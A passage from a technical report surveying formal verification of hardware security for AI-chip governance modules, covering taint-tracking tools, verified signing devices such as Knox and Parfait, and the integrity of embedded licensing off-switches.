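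The number of false alarms therefore depends on how the logic is written as well as on what it computes. Hu, Becker and colleagues (2016) found in *Imprecise Security* that synthesis software can lower or raise that number. Removing redundant logic can eliminate a reconvergence, while sharing one block between two uses to save area can create one.

### What soundness means

A taint scheme is sound if it never misses a flow. More precisely, if two runs of the modeled design with the same public inputs violate noninterference, simulating either run with only the source marked as tainted must taint the sink.

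This is because an untainted signal has the same value in every run with those public inputs. The public inputs themselves have this property. A gate's rule leaves the output untainted only when no change to the tainted inputs could alter it, so if the gate's untainted inputs have the property, an untainted output does too. Registers carry both value and taint into the next cycle, so the argument extends through any number of gates and cycles, and a design built from soundly tracked parts is soundly tracked as a whole. Precision does not carry over from the parts to the whole, as the example with c and d shows.

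A sound scheme may raise false alarms, but it does not miss flows within its model, so the absence of an alarm is a guarantee. That guarantee has the same limits as a two-copy proof. Tiwari and colleagues excluded power use, radio emissions and physical tampering, none of which appears in a gate-level model. The guarantee also does not cover sources that the engineer forgot to mark, and it depends on the library of taint rules being correct. In Compass, a 2026 system described below, people designed those rules by hand.

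### From gates to operators to cells

Tiwari and colleagues called their method gate-level information flow tracking, or GLIFT. Its main advantage is that all digital flows take the same form at gate level. In source text, the statement "if the key bit is 1, wait another cycle" never copies the key, so a tool that follows only assignments would miss the leak. Synthesis turns the condition into a multiplexer whose select signal is the key bit, and taint passes through it as it does through any other logic. GLIFT therefore catches timing leaks, provided they show up in the clocked logic.

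The first GLIFT design was a small processor with taint logic built permanently into its hardware to track flows as it ran. On a programmable chip, the tracking increased the processor's area by 70 percent and reduced its top clock speed from 131 to 129 MHz. The processor was also much harder to program than an ordinary one. When an ordinary processor branches on a tainted value, the register that selects the next instruction becomes tainted, and soon so does everything that later instructions write. This taint reflects a real flow, because the branch affects when all later steps happen. Tiwari and colleagues prevented this spread by leaving out conditional jumps, fixing the number of times each loop runs, and restricting how programs address memory.

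GLIFT has two weaknesses for verifying ordinary designs. An adder or multiplier becomes many gates, each with its own taint logic, and signals that reconverge among those gates cause false alarms. RTLIFT, introduced in *Register Transfer Level Information Flow Tracking for Provably Secure Hardware Design* (Ardeshiricham, Hu and colleagues, 2017), instead applies one taint rule to each operator in the RTL code, such as "+" or "&". It treats an if-statement as a single multiplexer, which removes the false alarm inside the multiplexer. The user can choose naive or precise rules separately for data and control. An engineer looking for timing leaks, for example, can use precise rules for control and naive ones for arithmetic.

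Ardeshiricham and colleagues checked whether the key in a 128-bit RSA circuit could influence its `ready` signal. RTLIFT found the flow in under ten minutes, while GLIFT had not finished after an hour. The key never changes whether `ready` eventually rises, so the flow had to be a timing leak, like the one in the signing circuit from section 1. RTLIFT was also more precise, as GLIFT marked between 3 and 37 more output bits as tainted for every 100 random inputs to various adders, multipliers and case statements.

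A test on a shared bus checked whether one device's requests could affect when another device got access. It used two arbiters, and only the second needed the precise rules. The first gave every device a fixed time slot, and the naive rules were enough to prove that no device's requests affected another's access. The second gave fixed slots to two groups of devices and let the members of each group take turns. For this arbiter, the naive rules reported a flow between the groups, but the precise rules proved that there was none.

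RTLIFT has to interpret the hardware language, including nested conditions, cases and loops, and it cannot remove reconvergences that the designer wrote into the source text. *CellIFT* (Solt, Gras and Razavi, 2022) avoids the first problem by working on cells, the simple operations such as adders, comparators and multiplexers that synthesis software produces partway through its job. There are a limited number of cell types, so a rule for each type covers any digital design the software can read. Solt and colleagues added taint logic to five designs based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, including one complete system-on-chip. Simulation ran 21 to 61 times faster than with the previous best method and was no less precise. The only earlier tool that covered every construct could not process two of the five designs.

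CellIFT's precision requires a lot of extra logic. *Compass* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that CellIFT's taint logic increased the gate count of four processors by an average of 293 percent, whereas self-composition adds 100 percent. Large memories add to the overhead because every stored bit needs a taint bit. Users generally shrink memories or replace them with models, according to *CellIFT*'s project page.

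### All runs or only the runs tried

An engineer can use the same taint logic for model checking or simulation. "The sink's taint bit is never 1" is a condition on single runs, so an ordinary model checker can try to prove it for every run of the design. In simulation, the engineer runs the design on chosen inputs and watches the bit. Simulation can handle much larger designs, but, as *SPARC* (2026) notes, it offers no guarantee about paths that the inputs did not exercise.

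Simulation with taint still covers far more than ordinary simulation. If the sink stays unmarked in one run, then by the soundness argument no other value of the source could have changed it with the same public inputs, so that one run covers every possible key.

This helps expose the debug setting from section 1, which forces `permit` to 1 when a debug input has one particular 64-bit value. The engineer can mark the debug input as the source and simulate a chip that has run out of allowance. Whatever value the input has, some other value would change the result of the comparison, so the comparison's output is tainted. The taint then reaches `permit`, so the engineer finds in one run a path that ordinary testing might take centuries to trigger.

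However, suppose the setting also requires a test mode, which a separate, unmarked signal selects. If no test turns that mode on, the signal stays at an untainted 0, the precise rule blocks the taint, and the simulation gives no warning. The naive rule would give one, because it ignores values. Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner note that imprecise tracking can be useful for finding violations that occur only under rare conditions, such as a malicious circuit that leaks only when triggered. Imprecise tracking also raises alarms about harmless paths, such as those from a permanently disabled debug port. A model checker avoids this trade-off if it can finish, because it checks every possible value of the unmarked signals.

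### Compass

GLIFT and CellIFT use the same kind of rule everywhere in a design, and RTLIFT makes only one choice for data and one for control. Most of a design does not need precise rules, which matter mainly where secret and public data mix. If a key should never enter some part of a processor, a single taint bit for the whole part is enough to detect the key if it gets in. But choosing among even three rules for each of a processor's 193,000 gates gives 3¹⁹³⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to try.

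Compass starts with the cheapest scheme, one taint bit per module and naive rules throughout, and adds precision only in response to false alarms:

1. A model checker looks for a run that taints the sink. If it proves that none exists, the work is done.
2. If it finds one, Compass checks whether the alarm is real. It runs two copies of the design with that run's public inputs, gives one copy the original secret, and leaves the other copy's secret open. This is much easier than a full two-copy proof, because most of the values are already fixed and the run is short.
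3. If the alarm is false, Compass traces the taint backward from the sink to a place where an imprecise rule introduced it. The user puts a more precise rule there and repeats the process until the alarm disappears, then returns to step 1.

A poor choice in step 3 can't make the scheme unsound, because every rule in the library is sound, but it does make the scheme larger than necessary. If no better rule removes the alarm, the likely cause is reconvergence, and Compass prompts the user to write a special rule for a larger block. This never happened in the published experiments.

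Yang and colleagues tested Compass on speculative execution, in which a processor guesses the outcome of a branch and runs ahead before checking the guess. If the guess is wrong, instructions that should never have run can leave traces of secret data, for example in the memory addresses they access. They set out to prove, roughly, that a program that leaks nothing on a simple machine running one instruction at a time also leaks nothing on the real processor. Where the table gives a cycle count, the proof did not finish and covers only that many cycles after reset. Compass had 24 hours for its final check, and the other two methods had seven days.

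| Processor | Gates | Self-composition | CellIFT | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodor | 43,100 | proved in 23 hours | proved in 1.6 hours | proved in 5.2 minutes |
| Rocket | 187,000 | 19 cycles | 41 cycles | 159 cycles |
| ProSpeCT-S | 613,000 | 29 cycles | 29 cycles | 29 cycles |
| BOOM-S | 1,051,000 | 22 cycles | 26 cycles | 28 cycles |

The 5.2 minutes for Sodor include refining the taint scheme, and the final proof took only 9.8 seconds. Sodor needed 12 refinements, compared with 74 for Rocket and 161 for BOOM-S. On average, Compass added 46 percent more gates, compared with 293 percent for CellIFT. In simulations of ordinary programs on three of the processors, Compass reduced the overhead from 351 to 205 percent, so a run took about three times as long as it would without taint logic, down from four and a half times.

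Compass's gains shrink on more complex processors. On ProSpeCT-S and BOOM-S, which execute instructions out of order, as soon as their operands are ready, Compass covered at most two more cycles than CellIFT. It was faster, reaching 29 cycles on ProSpeCT-S in 15 hours, while CellIFT took 47 hours and self-composition took 76. Even these results required very small memories. Each cache held 64 bytes, enough for 16 instructions, and served as the processor's main memory.

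SecIC3, the two-copy method from section 2, needed only seconds for Rocket, but it proved a timing property over restricted inputs. Compass could not finish proving the speculation property for Rocket in a day. That property is much harder to prove because it covers every program that fits in the memory and meets the condition. Yang and colleagues did not compare Compass with SecIC3, so their figures do not show which would be faster on the same property.

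### CEGAR-T

In Compass, a person still chooses each new rule. CEGAR-T, which Fan and colleagues developed later, automates that choice and is meant for simulation rather than proof.

For each cell, CEGAR-T can move from the naive rule to the precise one in small steps. For example, a three-input AND gate might have a tainted input a, an untainted 0 at b and an untainted 1 at c. The naive rule marks the output as tainted, which is a false alarm because b forces the output to 0. CEGAR-T cancels the taint whenever b and c are both untainted and at least one of them is 0. Correcting only this exact combination of values would leave many similar false alarms, and the fully precise rule might add logic that the design never needs. CEGAR-T chooses which cells to correct with a Max-SAT solver, a relative of the SAT solver that also minimizes a quantity, here the number of cells changed.

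CEGAR-T works in two phases. It first simulates random tests and uses each false alarm to refine the taint logic. It then freezes the taint logic and runs a much larger set of tests. It checks any remaining alarm by simulating the same run with precise taint rules. If the sink is still tainted, it runs a two-copy search with one copy fixed to that run. This search also detects false alarms caused by reconvergence.

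Fan and colleagues tested six processor cores to see whether data in the registers could affect when instructions complete in programs that used only instructions that should take constant time. The largest core, Mega-BOOM, has 136,000 cells. CellIFT multiplied that number by 5.81 and slowed simulation by a factor of 143.72. Across all six cores, the geometric mean slowdown was a factor of 34.65 with CellIFT and 1.79 with CEGAR-T. CEGAR-T had to refine only 751 cells on Mega-BOOM, and in 200,000 final tests no core produced more than two false alarms. None of the tests found a real leak.

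Part of this improvement comes from CEGAR-T using one taint bit for each multi-bit word, whereas CellIFT uses one for every bit. Precise rules with one taint bit per word reduce the mean slowdown to 6.16 even without refinement. Refinement reduces it by a further factor of about 3.4. Word-level taint can cause false alarms in designs that pack several fields into one word, because one secret bit marks the whole word.

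The experiment also showed that the simplest taint logic can be the slowest to use. With naive rules and no refinement, the mean slowdown was 67.17, worse than CellIFT's, because checking false alarms took more than 70 percent of the time.

CellIFT's slowdown was a factor of about 4.5 in the Compass experiments and 34.65 in the CEGAR-T experiments. The cores, test programs and implementations differed, so CEGAR-T's slowdown of 1.79 cannot be compared directly with Compass's slowdown of about three. CEGAR-T also left memory out of the model, and its results cover only the random tests it ran. The 200,000 final tests contained 50 instructions each, or 10 million in total. A core that completes a billion instructions per second would run them in a hundredth of a second.

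### A security block and a full accelerator

A complete proof is feasible for a design of Sodor's size, 43,100 gates, even for a demanding property. Central parts of a governance module, such as a license checker, an allowance counter or the controller of a signing circuit, could well be this small or smaller, and they need little memory. A root of trust that runs firmware is harder to verify because it contains a processor whose program would not fit into 64 bytes. An engineer would have to prove the hardware with a reduced memory and then argue that the result also holds with the full memory.

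An H100 is far too large for these methods. BOOM-S, the largest design in the Compass experiments, has about a million gates, or very roughly four million transistors at four per gate, and the proof on it stopped at 28 cycles. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, nearly 20,000 times as many. Better taint logic alone will not close this gap, because Compass shrinks only the logic it adds, and the model checker still has to check the whole original design.

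Proofs can go further when engineers guide them. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) describes an earlier project, UPEC, that proved a defense against speculative leaks on BOOM. But the paper reports that such proofs require engineers to find many of the invariants by hand, using detailed knowledge of the particular design, and that the work does not transfer easily to another processor. An accelerator maker that releases a new design every year or two would have to repeat much of this work each time.

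A more practical approach is to verify the module separately and assume nothing about the rest of the chip. The engineer lets every input to the module take any value in any cycle. The proof then holds however the rest of the accelerator behaves, even if the owner controls it completely. This approach may also raise false alarms about inputs that the real accelerator would never send, and each one needs either a change to the module or an assumption that someone must justify.

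This works only if signals can't bypass the module's ports. The proof doesn't cover a scan chain that reaches the key registers by another route, or the wiring that should carry `permit` to the arithmetic units. Checking those connections requires analyzing the larger chip, where coarse taint would help. In Rocket, Compass needed only one taint bit for an address-translation buffer with 2,015 bits of storage, because secrets never entered it. A key should never enter an accelerator's arithmetic units either, so one taint bit for each unit might be enough. At that scale, though, the engineer would probably have to rely on simulation, which could miss a path that opens only in an untested mode.

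## Proving that signatures and usage reports reveal nothing extra

A signature has to depend on the private key, so a working attestation block fails both kinds of check described so far. A two-copy proof finds two keys that give different signatures, and taint tracking marks the reply to the host computer as tainted. Both results are correct. Usage reports fail too, because their totals depend on what the chip has been computing, which may be confidential, and their signatures depend on a key.

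The engineer therefore has to prove a weaker property than noninterference, namely that the host learns nothing about the key beyond what the signature reveals. One published approach is to mark the signature as an allowed exception and check that information about the key cannot leave the device any other way. Another is to describe the whole device in a short specification, then prove that the device reveals no more than the specification allows.

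### Marking a permitted release

A permitted release, also called declassification, is an output that is allowed to depend on a secret. With taint tracking, the engineer clears the taint bit at the register that holds the finished signature. In a two-copy proof, the engineer can disconnect that register from the signing circuit and feed it the same arbitrary value in both copies. If the sinks still match in every cycle, the key has no other route to the host. If the engineer instead left the register connected and assumed that the two signatures were equal, the proof would miss nearly all the pairs of runs it should cover, because different keys almost always produce different signatures.

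*Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) cites Ironclad, a verified software system whose programmers used an explicit function to mark secret-dependent values as safe to output. Ironclad's proofs covered only software and did not rule out timing leaks.

A mark can hide a real leak because it applies to a place in the circuit, whatever value is there. If a forgotten debug setting loads the raw key into the signature register, the tool clears the taint on the key just as it would on a signature, and the check passes. If the engineer also marks the `done` signal as a permitted release, the check will miss the timing leak in the signing circuit from section 1, which finishes one cycle later when a key bit is 1.

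Even valid signatures can reveal the private key. ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, computes each signature from the message, the private key and a secret number called a nonce, which the signer must use only once. Each signature gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, the key and the nonce, so two signatures made with the same nonce are enough to work out the key. A circuit that reuses nonces still outputs only valid signatures, all through the marked register.

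The engineer could close these gaps by also proving that the register releases only the right signature, made with the right nonce. That requires an exact definition of the right output for every request. Once the engineer has that definition, it makes sense to check the whole device against it.

### The specification of a signing device

*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) develops this approach for hardware security modules (HSMs), separate devices that hold keys and perform a few sensitive operations for a host computer. The part of a governance module that signs reports does much the same job.

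The main example in the later work is an HSM that signs certificates with ECDSA. Its specification has three pieces of state: a signing key, a second key for generating nonces, and a 64-bit counter. The command `Initialize` loads the two keys and sets the counter to zero. The command `Sign` takes a message and does the following:

nonce = HMAC(nonce key, counter)

signature = ECDSA(message, signing key, nonce)

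counter = counter + 1

HMAC is a keyed hash function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The device returns an error when the counter reaches its maximum instead of restarting from zero, so the counter never repeats under the same nonce key, and neither do the nonces. No command returns either key. The specification is about 40 lines long, not counting the definitions of HMAC and ECDSA, which come from the verified cryptography library HACL\*.

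In the ordinary sense, an implementation refines a specification if it does only what the specification allows. This kind of refinement does not protect secrets if the specification allows more than one output (section 2). *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes how the confidentiality proofs for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, avoid this problem by making everything observable deterministic in the specification. The signing specification is also deterministic, because its state and the command determine the response.

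Determinism alone is not enough, however, because the specification and the circuit have different inputs and outputs:

| | Specification | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| State | two keys and a counter | every register and memory |
| Input | a command | levels on the input wires |
| Output | a signature or an error | levels on the output wires |
| One step | a whole command | one clock cycle |

The circuit takes tens of millions of cycles to execute a single `Sign` command. The specification does not define when each output wire should rise or fall, which is where a timing leak would appear. Information-preserving refinement is a way to compare the circuit with the specification despite this difference.

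### The real world and the ideal world

The definition compares two setups, called the real world and the ideal world. In the real world, a client uses the actual device. The client can act as an honest host and send commands through a driver, a program that translates each command into signals on the wires and the device's signals back into a response. It can also act as an attacker who controls the host, bypassing the driver and setting the input wires to anything it likes in each cycle. The client can switch at any time. Switching to direct control represents an attacker taking over the host, and switching back represents somebody resetting the device and moving it to a clean computer.

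The ideal world gives the client the same two interfaces but contains the specification instead of the device. Ordinary commands go straight to the specification. The wires connect to an emulator, a program that receives the input levels in each cycle and must produce the output levels. The emulator may send commands to the specification and use the responses, but it has no direct access to the keys or the counter. It also restarts from the same fixed state whenever the client switches to the wires, so it cannot retain information from an earlier attack.

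The device is an information-preserving refinement of the specification, for a given driver d, if:

there is an emulator e such that real(device, d) ≈ ideal(specification, e)

Here ≈ means the two worlds produce exactly the same sequences of inputs and outputs. A single emulator must work for every key, every sequence of wire inputs and every pattern of switching. The definition covers correctness as well as secrecy, because a client that uses the driver must get the responses the specification gives.

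### Why an emulator rules out extra leaks

The emulator never has the key, so nothing it puts on the wires can reveal more about the key than the specification's responses do. If nobody can distinguish the device's wires from the emulator's, the device reveals no more either. Athalye and colleagues explain that any attack that works on the device would also succeed against the emulator, which an attacker could run on an ordinary computer and connect to the specification. Anyone who could steal the key from the signing device could therefore also work it out from signatures alone, which would mean breaking the cryptography.

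No suitable emulator exists for a leaky device. One example is the circuit whose `done` signal rises one cycle later when a key bit is 1. The emulator can obtain the correct signature from the specification, but it has no practical way to find the key bit, so it cannot reliably raise `done` in the correct cycle for every key.

The definition is meaningful for cryptography only if the emulator is efficient, because an emulator with unlimited computing power could calculate the private key from public information and then imitate a leaky device perfectly. Athalye notes that the proof tools do not fully check the emulator's efficiency, so people have to read its code. The published emulators are simple enough to make this easy. In each cycle, they send at most one command to the specification and do about as much computation as the circuit itself.

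These emulators all work the same way. The circuit's structure and firmware are public, so the emulator runs its own copy of the circuit with dummy data in place of the secrets. When the copy is about to save the result of a command, the emulator reads the command from the copy, sends it to the specification, and puts the response back into the copy, which transmits it over the wires as usual. If a secret affects timing anywhere in the real circuit, the copy will take a different number of cycles, and the proof will fail.

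This is close to self-composition, with the real key in one copy and a dummy in the other. But the emulator's copy also receives the real signature from the specification, so the two outputs can match. No one has to mark a register as safe. If the forgotten debug setting put the raw key on the wires, the emulator could not produce it.

### Knox

Athalye and colleagues built a tool, Knox, to prove this property. Knox runs the circuit and its firmware with symbols in place of unknown values, then uses a solver to check that the device and the emulator produce the same outputs. To cover inputs of any length, it continues until every new set of states lies inside a set it has already checked. These sets form an inductive invariant, which would be far too complicated to write by hand for a processor running real firmware. The developer guides the search with hints, but the solver checks each one,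 so a bad hint can only slow or stop the proof.

Athalye and colleagues verified three devices: one that releases a backup key to anyone with the right PIN, one that hashes passwords with a secret, and a token that generates one-time login codes. The token has 2,950 lines of hardware description and 360 lines of C and assembly. They specified it in 10 lines, not counting the definition of the algorithm that generates the login codes.

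The proof attempt on the PIN device exposed a subtle bug. The device was supposed to stop after ten wrong guesses, but the time at which it saved its guess count depended on whether the guess was right, so an attacker could get around the limit by cutting the power at the right moment. The program was otherwise correct, and its PIN comparison took constant time. The definition catches such bugs because the emulator can query only the specification, which stops giving answers after ten wrong guesses. Usage counters and license allowances must also survive power cuts, and their likely attacker controls the power supply.

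Knox could not handle public-key cryptography, which attestation needs. ECDSA's specification is a short piece of mathematics, but the firmware splits large numbers into machine words and uses many arithmetic shortcuts. The solver could not prove in one step that the firmware, which runs for tens of millions of cycles, produces the signature in the specification.

### Parfait

*Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presents a solution. Its framework, Parfait, divides the proof among five descriptions of the device: the specification, a program in a C-like language designed for proofs, the same program in C, its assembly code, and the complete circuit with its firmware. The paper proves that information-preserving refinement is transitive, so if each description reveals no more than the one before it, the circuit reveals no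 more than the specification.

Each step can use the most suitable method. Parfait's developers proved that the program matches the specification by building on HACL\*'s existing proofs, so the solver did not have to work out again why the arithmetic shortcuts are correct. Compilers with their own correctness proofs produced the C and assembly code. Only the last step, which compares the assembly code with the circuit, involves timing. Parfait runs the two side by side, and at frequent intervals it proves that corresponding registers hold equal values, then replaces both values with one new symbol. This splits a problem the solver could not handle whole into hundreds of millions of small ones.

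Athalye and colleagues verified two applications on two small processors. One processor was Ibex, from OpenTitan, and the other was PicoRV32.

| Device | Specification | Software | Hardware | Time for hardware proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA signer on Ibex | 40 lines | 2,300 lines | 13,500 lines | 80 hours |
| ECDSA signer on PicoRV32 | 40 lines | 2,300 lines | 3,000 lines | 100 hours |
| Password hasher on Ibex | 30 lines | 1,000 lines | 13,500 lines | 6 minutes |
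| Password hasher on PicoRV32 | 30 lines | 1,000 lines | 3,000 lines | 8 minutes |

The simpler processor took longer to verify because it needs more cycles to run the same program. The 80 and 100 hours are single-threaded computer time. Once the framework existed, adding the second application and moving to the second processor each took a developer two hours.

The property is strict enough to constrain the signer's timing. HACL\*'s signing function can fail for several reasons, such as an unsuitable nonce, but the specification returns the same error for all of them. If the device returned early for one reason, its timing would reveal something that the specification does not. The firmware therefore always computes a signature and then blanks it out if any check failed. The proof would also have failed if a compiler optimization had ended a comparison early, or if a multiply instruction's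 duration had depended on its operands.

Athalye and colleagues used a slightly modified version of Ibex, the processor in OpenTitan. They removed its asynchronous resets, which the tool does not support, and replaced its multiplier with a simpler description to speed up the proof. They stored the keys in ferroelectric memory because the data sheets for flash memory do not give exact timing.

### What the Parfait proof relies on

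The specification and about 100 lines of driver code are the only developer-written code that the proof takes on trust. The rest of the trusted base is larger and includes HACL\*'s definitions of the cryptography, two compilers, three proof tools and the solver that two of them use. Athalye and colleagues connected the results from the three tools with an argument on paper, which no computer has checked. One of the compilers also has only a partial proof, again on paper. An ordinary compiler, GCC, translates the rest of the firmware, but the proof does not depend on it because the last step examines the finished binary.

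The threat model covers an attacker who sets every input wire and reads every output wire in every cycle. It excludes physical side channels, such as power use and radiation, and electrical attacks, such as applying the wrong voltage to a pin. These exclusions are reasonable for a server that an attacker has broken into remotely, which is the case Parfait addresses, but less reasonable for a governance module, whose owner has physical access to the chip.

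The verified signer is also slow. At 100 MHz it produces 1.1 signatures per second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial devices. The main cause is the verified compiler, since the same code compiled with GCC reaches 8.1 signatures per second. The verified signer is fast enough for a daily usage report but far too slow for a location check that times the whole signed reply, because light could travel about 270,000 kilometers while the device was signing.

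### Random numbers

Parfait's signer derives its nonces from a stored key because the original definition does not allow true randomness. Many security chips use a physical random number generator for tasks such as creating keys, and a governance module that generated its own attestation key would probably need one too.

*Verifying Hardware Security Modules With True Random Number Generators* (Zhao, 2024) extended the definition to cover such devices. A specification that only lets a new secret take any value is too permissive, because it would accept a device that always set the secret to zero, or a device whose "random" output was part of another secret.

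Zhao's definition instead gives both worlds the same random bits. The real device draws bits from its generator, the specification calls a function that supplies a random bit, and the two worlds must behave identically for every sequence of bits. If the specification builds a secret from 160 new random bits, the device must do the same and cannot substitute a constant or reuse old bits.

Zhao built Karatroc, a tool for such proofs, and tried it on a random byte generator and a password hasher that creates its own secret. Zhao reports no significant increase in proof length or running time over earlier methods. Neither device uses public-key signatures, so no published proof in this line of work covers a signer that draws its nonces from a physical generator. The main version also assumes a generator that delivers one new bit per clock cycle, and support for generators that make the circuit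 wait is only preliminary.

The proof does not show that the generator is random. Because the two worlds must match for every sequence of bits, they also match when a faulty generator produces only zeros. Anyone can then guess the device's secret, even though the device follows its specification exactly.

### From signing devices to governance modules

An attestation block is much like Parfait's signer. Its specification would add the stored measurements to the state, and its main command would take the verifier's fresh number and return a signature over that number and the measurements. Verifying such a block on a small processor looks feasible with existing tools, provided the block works alone, runs fixed firmware and handles one request at a time. A firmware update would require rerunning the hardware proof, which takes only 80 hours.

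*Granite* (2026) may reduce the need for such reruns. It verifies a processor one submodule at a time, adding to each submodule's specification a list of the inputs that its timing may depend on. This produces a general statement of what the processor's timing can reveal, whereas Parfait's proof covers only one program on one processor.

Usage reporting is harder because a usage counter has inputs that Parfait's devices lack. The counter must receive signals from the arithmetic units, and the owner should be able to affect those signals only by running computations. Athalye lists trusted inputs of this kind as future work, using the example of a confirmation button on a login token. The definition does help with signals from the host, because it requires any sequence of them to have the same effect as some sequence of permitted commands. If the specification has no command that lowers the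 usage total, the owner cannot lower it through the modeled wires.

Parfait does not support much of what a usage counter on an AI accelerator would need. The counter would have to keep counting while the module signs a report, but Parfait's devices finish one command before starting the next. The arithmetic units may run on a different clock from the module. The host would probably communicate over PCIe, a much more complicated link than the four-wire serial connection in the published proofs. Parfait also does not support dedicated cryptographic circuits, which would be the natural way to speed up signing.

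The theory also lacks a way to combine a verified device with parts the verifier cannot inspect. A manufacturer that kept its accelerator secret would want outsiders to accept a proof about the module plus a stated assumption about the rest of the chip. Athalye says this kind of composition still has to be worked out.

### Errors in the specification

An information-preserving refinement is exactly as secure as its specification, and Athalye states that Parfait cannot handle attacks that exploit mistakes in the specification. For example, the signing specification accepts `Initialize` at any time. The command overwrites the old signing key without revealing it, so this does not harm the key's secrecy. A usage reporter adapted from this specification might let the same command reset the usage total to zero. The owner could then erase the record at any time, and the proof would still succeed.

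It is also easy to make the usage counter too small. The signing specification stops when its 64-bit counter reaches its maximum, which no device will ever do at one signature per second. But a 64-bit count of operations would reach its maximum in about five hours on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the specification lets the total wrap around to zero, a verified device will do the same.

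A specification can also release more than it appears to. Suppose it returns the exact total as often as anyone asks. Each reply contains only a number, but thousands of replies per second would trace the chip's activity in detail and could reveal something about the model it is running. Rounding the total to the nearest 10¹⁹ operations would help, because constant requests to the same chip would then reveal only its average speed over periods of nearly three hours. The rounding would change a total of 10²¹ by at most half a percent. Limiting the module to one report per day would also work, but that needs a real-time clock, which the definition does not yet support.

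Engineers can check some of these points on the specification itself, which is thousands of lines shorter than the implementation. Athalye and colleagues suggest noninterference for this purpose. For a usage report, the requirement could be that any two histories of work, h and h′, satisfy:

if rounded total(h) = rounded total(h′) at every request, then reports(h) = reports(h′)

Here "reports" means the contents of the reports before signing. The signing specification would pass this test, but a specification that added the name of the current program to each report would fail it.

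Commercial hardware security modules often let users export one key encrypted under another, and a series of individually reasonable commands can expose a key. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (2021) models a real command set and proves that keys created as non-extractable never leak, however a user combines the commands. The proof does not cover whether a particular circuit implements the commands correctly, so it complements Parfait.

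Neither kind of proof can determine what the counter should count. The specification might tell it to add one for every matrix instruction, although large matrices take far more arithmetic than small ones. Or it might tell it to count only floating-point operations, which would miss work done with integers. Either way, every proof in this section could hold and the device could still report a total that is a poor measure of the computation a regulator wanted to track.

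## Checking that a shutdown or licensing control cannot be bypassed

Confidentiality restricts where a secret can go, while integrity restricts what can affect a trusted value, such as a license allowance or the `permit` bit that depends on it. Li, Mao and Zdancewic treat the two as mirror images in *Information Integrity Policies* and credit the observation to Biba, who wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). The definition of noninterference from section 2 still applies, with the owner's untrusted inputs as the source and the protected state as the sink.

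The symmetry is not perfect in practice. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, points out that nobody can leak a secret without first reading it, but anyone with write access can introduce bad data without reading anything. Keeping an untrusted component away from the key therefore stops it from leaking the key, while protecting the allowance requires controlling every route by which anything could write to it.

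### Why a valid license breaks the plain property

A license is an untrusted input that must be able to raise the allowance. If a two-copy check gives one copy a valid license and the other a forged one, it will therefore find different allowances and report a violation.

Li and colleagues note that pure noninterference is usually too restrictive for this reason. The usual remedy is endorsement, which lets a system treat untrusted data as trusted after checking it, for example by verifying a digital signature. Endorsement is the integrity counterpart of a permitted release of secret data. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) defines it as "treating information as more trustworthy than information that has influenced it", and proposes a condition on when a program may do this. The condition is defined by comparing four runs of the program, rather than the two used for noninterference.

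Endorsement relies on the check being correct. If a faulty signature circuit accepts every license, the engineer's tool still treats the result as trusted, and the proof succeeds. Noninterference also does not show that a value is correct. If a designer mistakenly sets the allowance to a million at power-on, no untrusted input has influenced it, so the property holds and the chip runs without a license. Li and colleagues conclude that integrity defined only as the mirror image of confidentiality gives weak guarantees. A license check therefore also needs ordinary correctness properties.

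### The embedded off-switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a license check built into an accelerator's circuits. Petrie's earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), put the check in firmware, where a physical attack on a single piece of security hardware could defeat it. The newer design spreads thousands of small, independent security blocks across the chip.

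Each block works as a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless someone keeps renewing permission. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location with no network connection. A renewal has three steps:

1. The block generates a nonce, here a random 128-bit number, and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
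2. If the authorizer approves further use, it signs a license that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature and the nonce. If both are right, it adds to its allowance.

The allowance starts at zero when the power comes on, rises by a specified amount when the block receives a valid license, and falls by one for each operation the block authorizes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

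The nonce prevents the owner from using one license twice. Petrie estimates that after 36 trillion licenses, the chance of a new nonce matching an old one would be about 10⁻²⁵. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a looser format, in which a license could carry its own ID number and the ID number of the device it is meant for.

Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as some addition logic or a switch that sends data packets left or right according to one bit of their address. If any such part stops, the overall computation goes wrong, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Even an attacker who can induce faults in a circuit would have to succeed in thousands of separate places.

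The blocks are small. The largest part is the circuit that checks signatures, for which Petrie cites a published design of under 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

### What the chip has to keep secret

The main version of the block needs only the authorizer's public key, so it stores no secret for the shutdown function that could leak from the chip. Someone who read every bit on the chip still couldn't sign a license. The authorizer still has to protect the private key, and Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it. A chip that also attests to its state needs its own private key.

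The nonce is not secret either, but the owner must not be able to control it, because a repeated nonce would make an old license valid again. Li and colleagues illustrate integrity by noninterference with a similar case, random numbers that an adversary cannot affect. Petrie suggests mixing several sources of randomness. Some blocks could instead build each nonce from the block's ID and a count of licenses used, without a random generator. They would store the count in antifuses, memory that can be written only once. Daily licenses for five years would use about 2,000 antifuse bits.

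Petrie also proposes adding blocks of other kinds, in case quantum computers or a mathematical advance break the signature scheme. Two of these variants bring the secret back:

- In the symmetric-key variant, the block and the authorizer share a 256-bit key, and the authorizer uses it to approve each nonce. Anyone who extracted the key could approve nonces for that block too.
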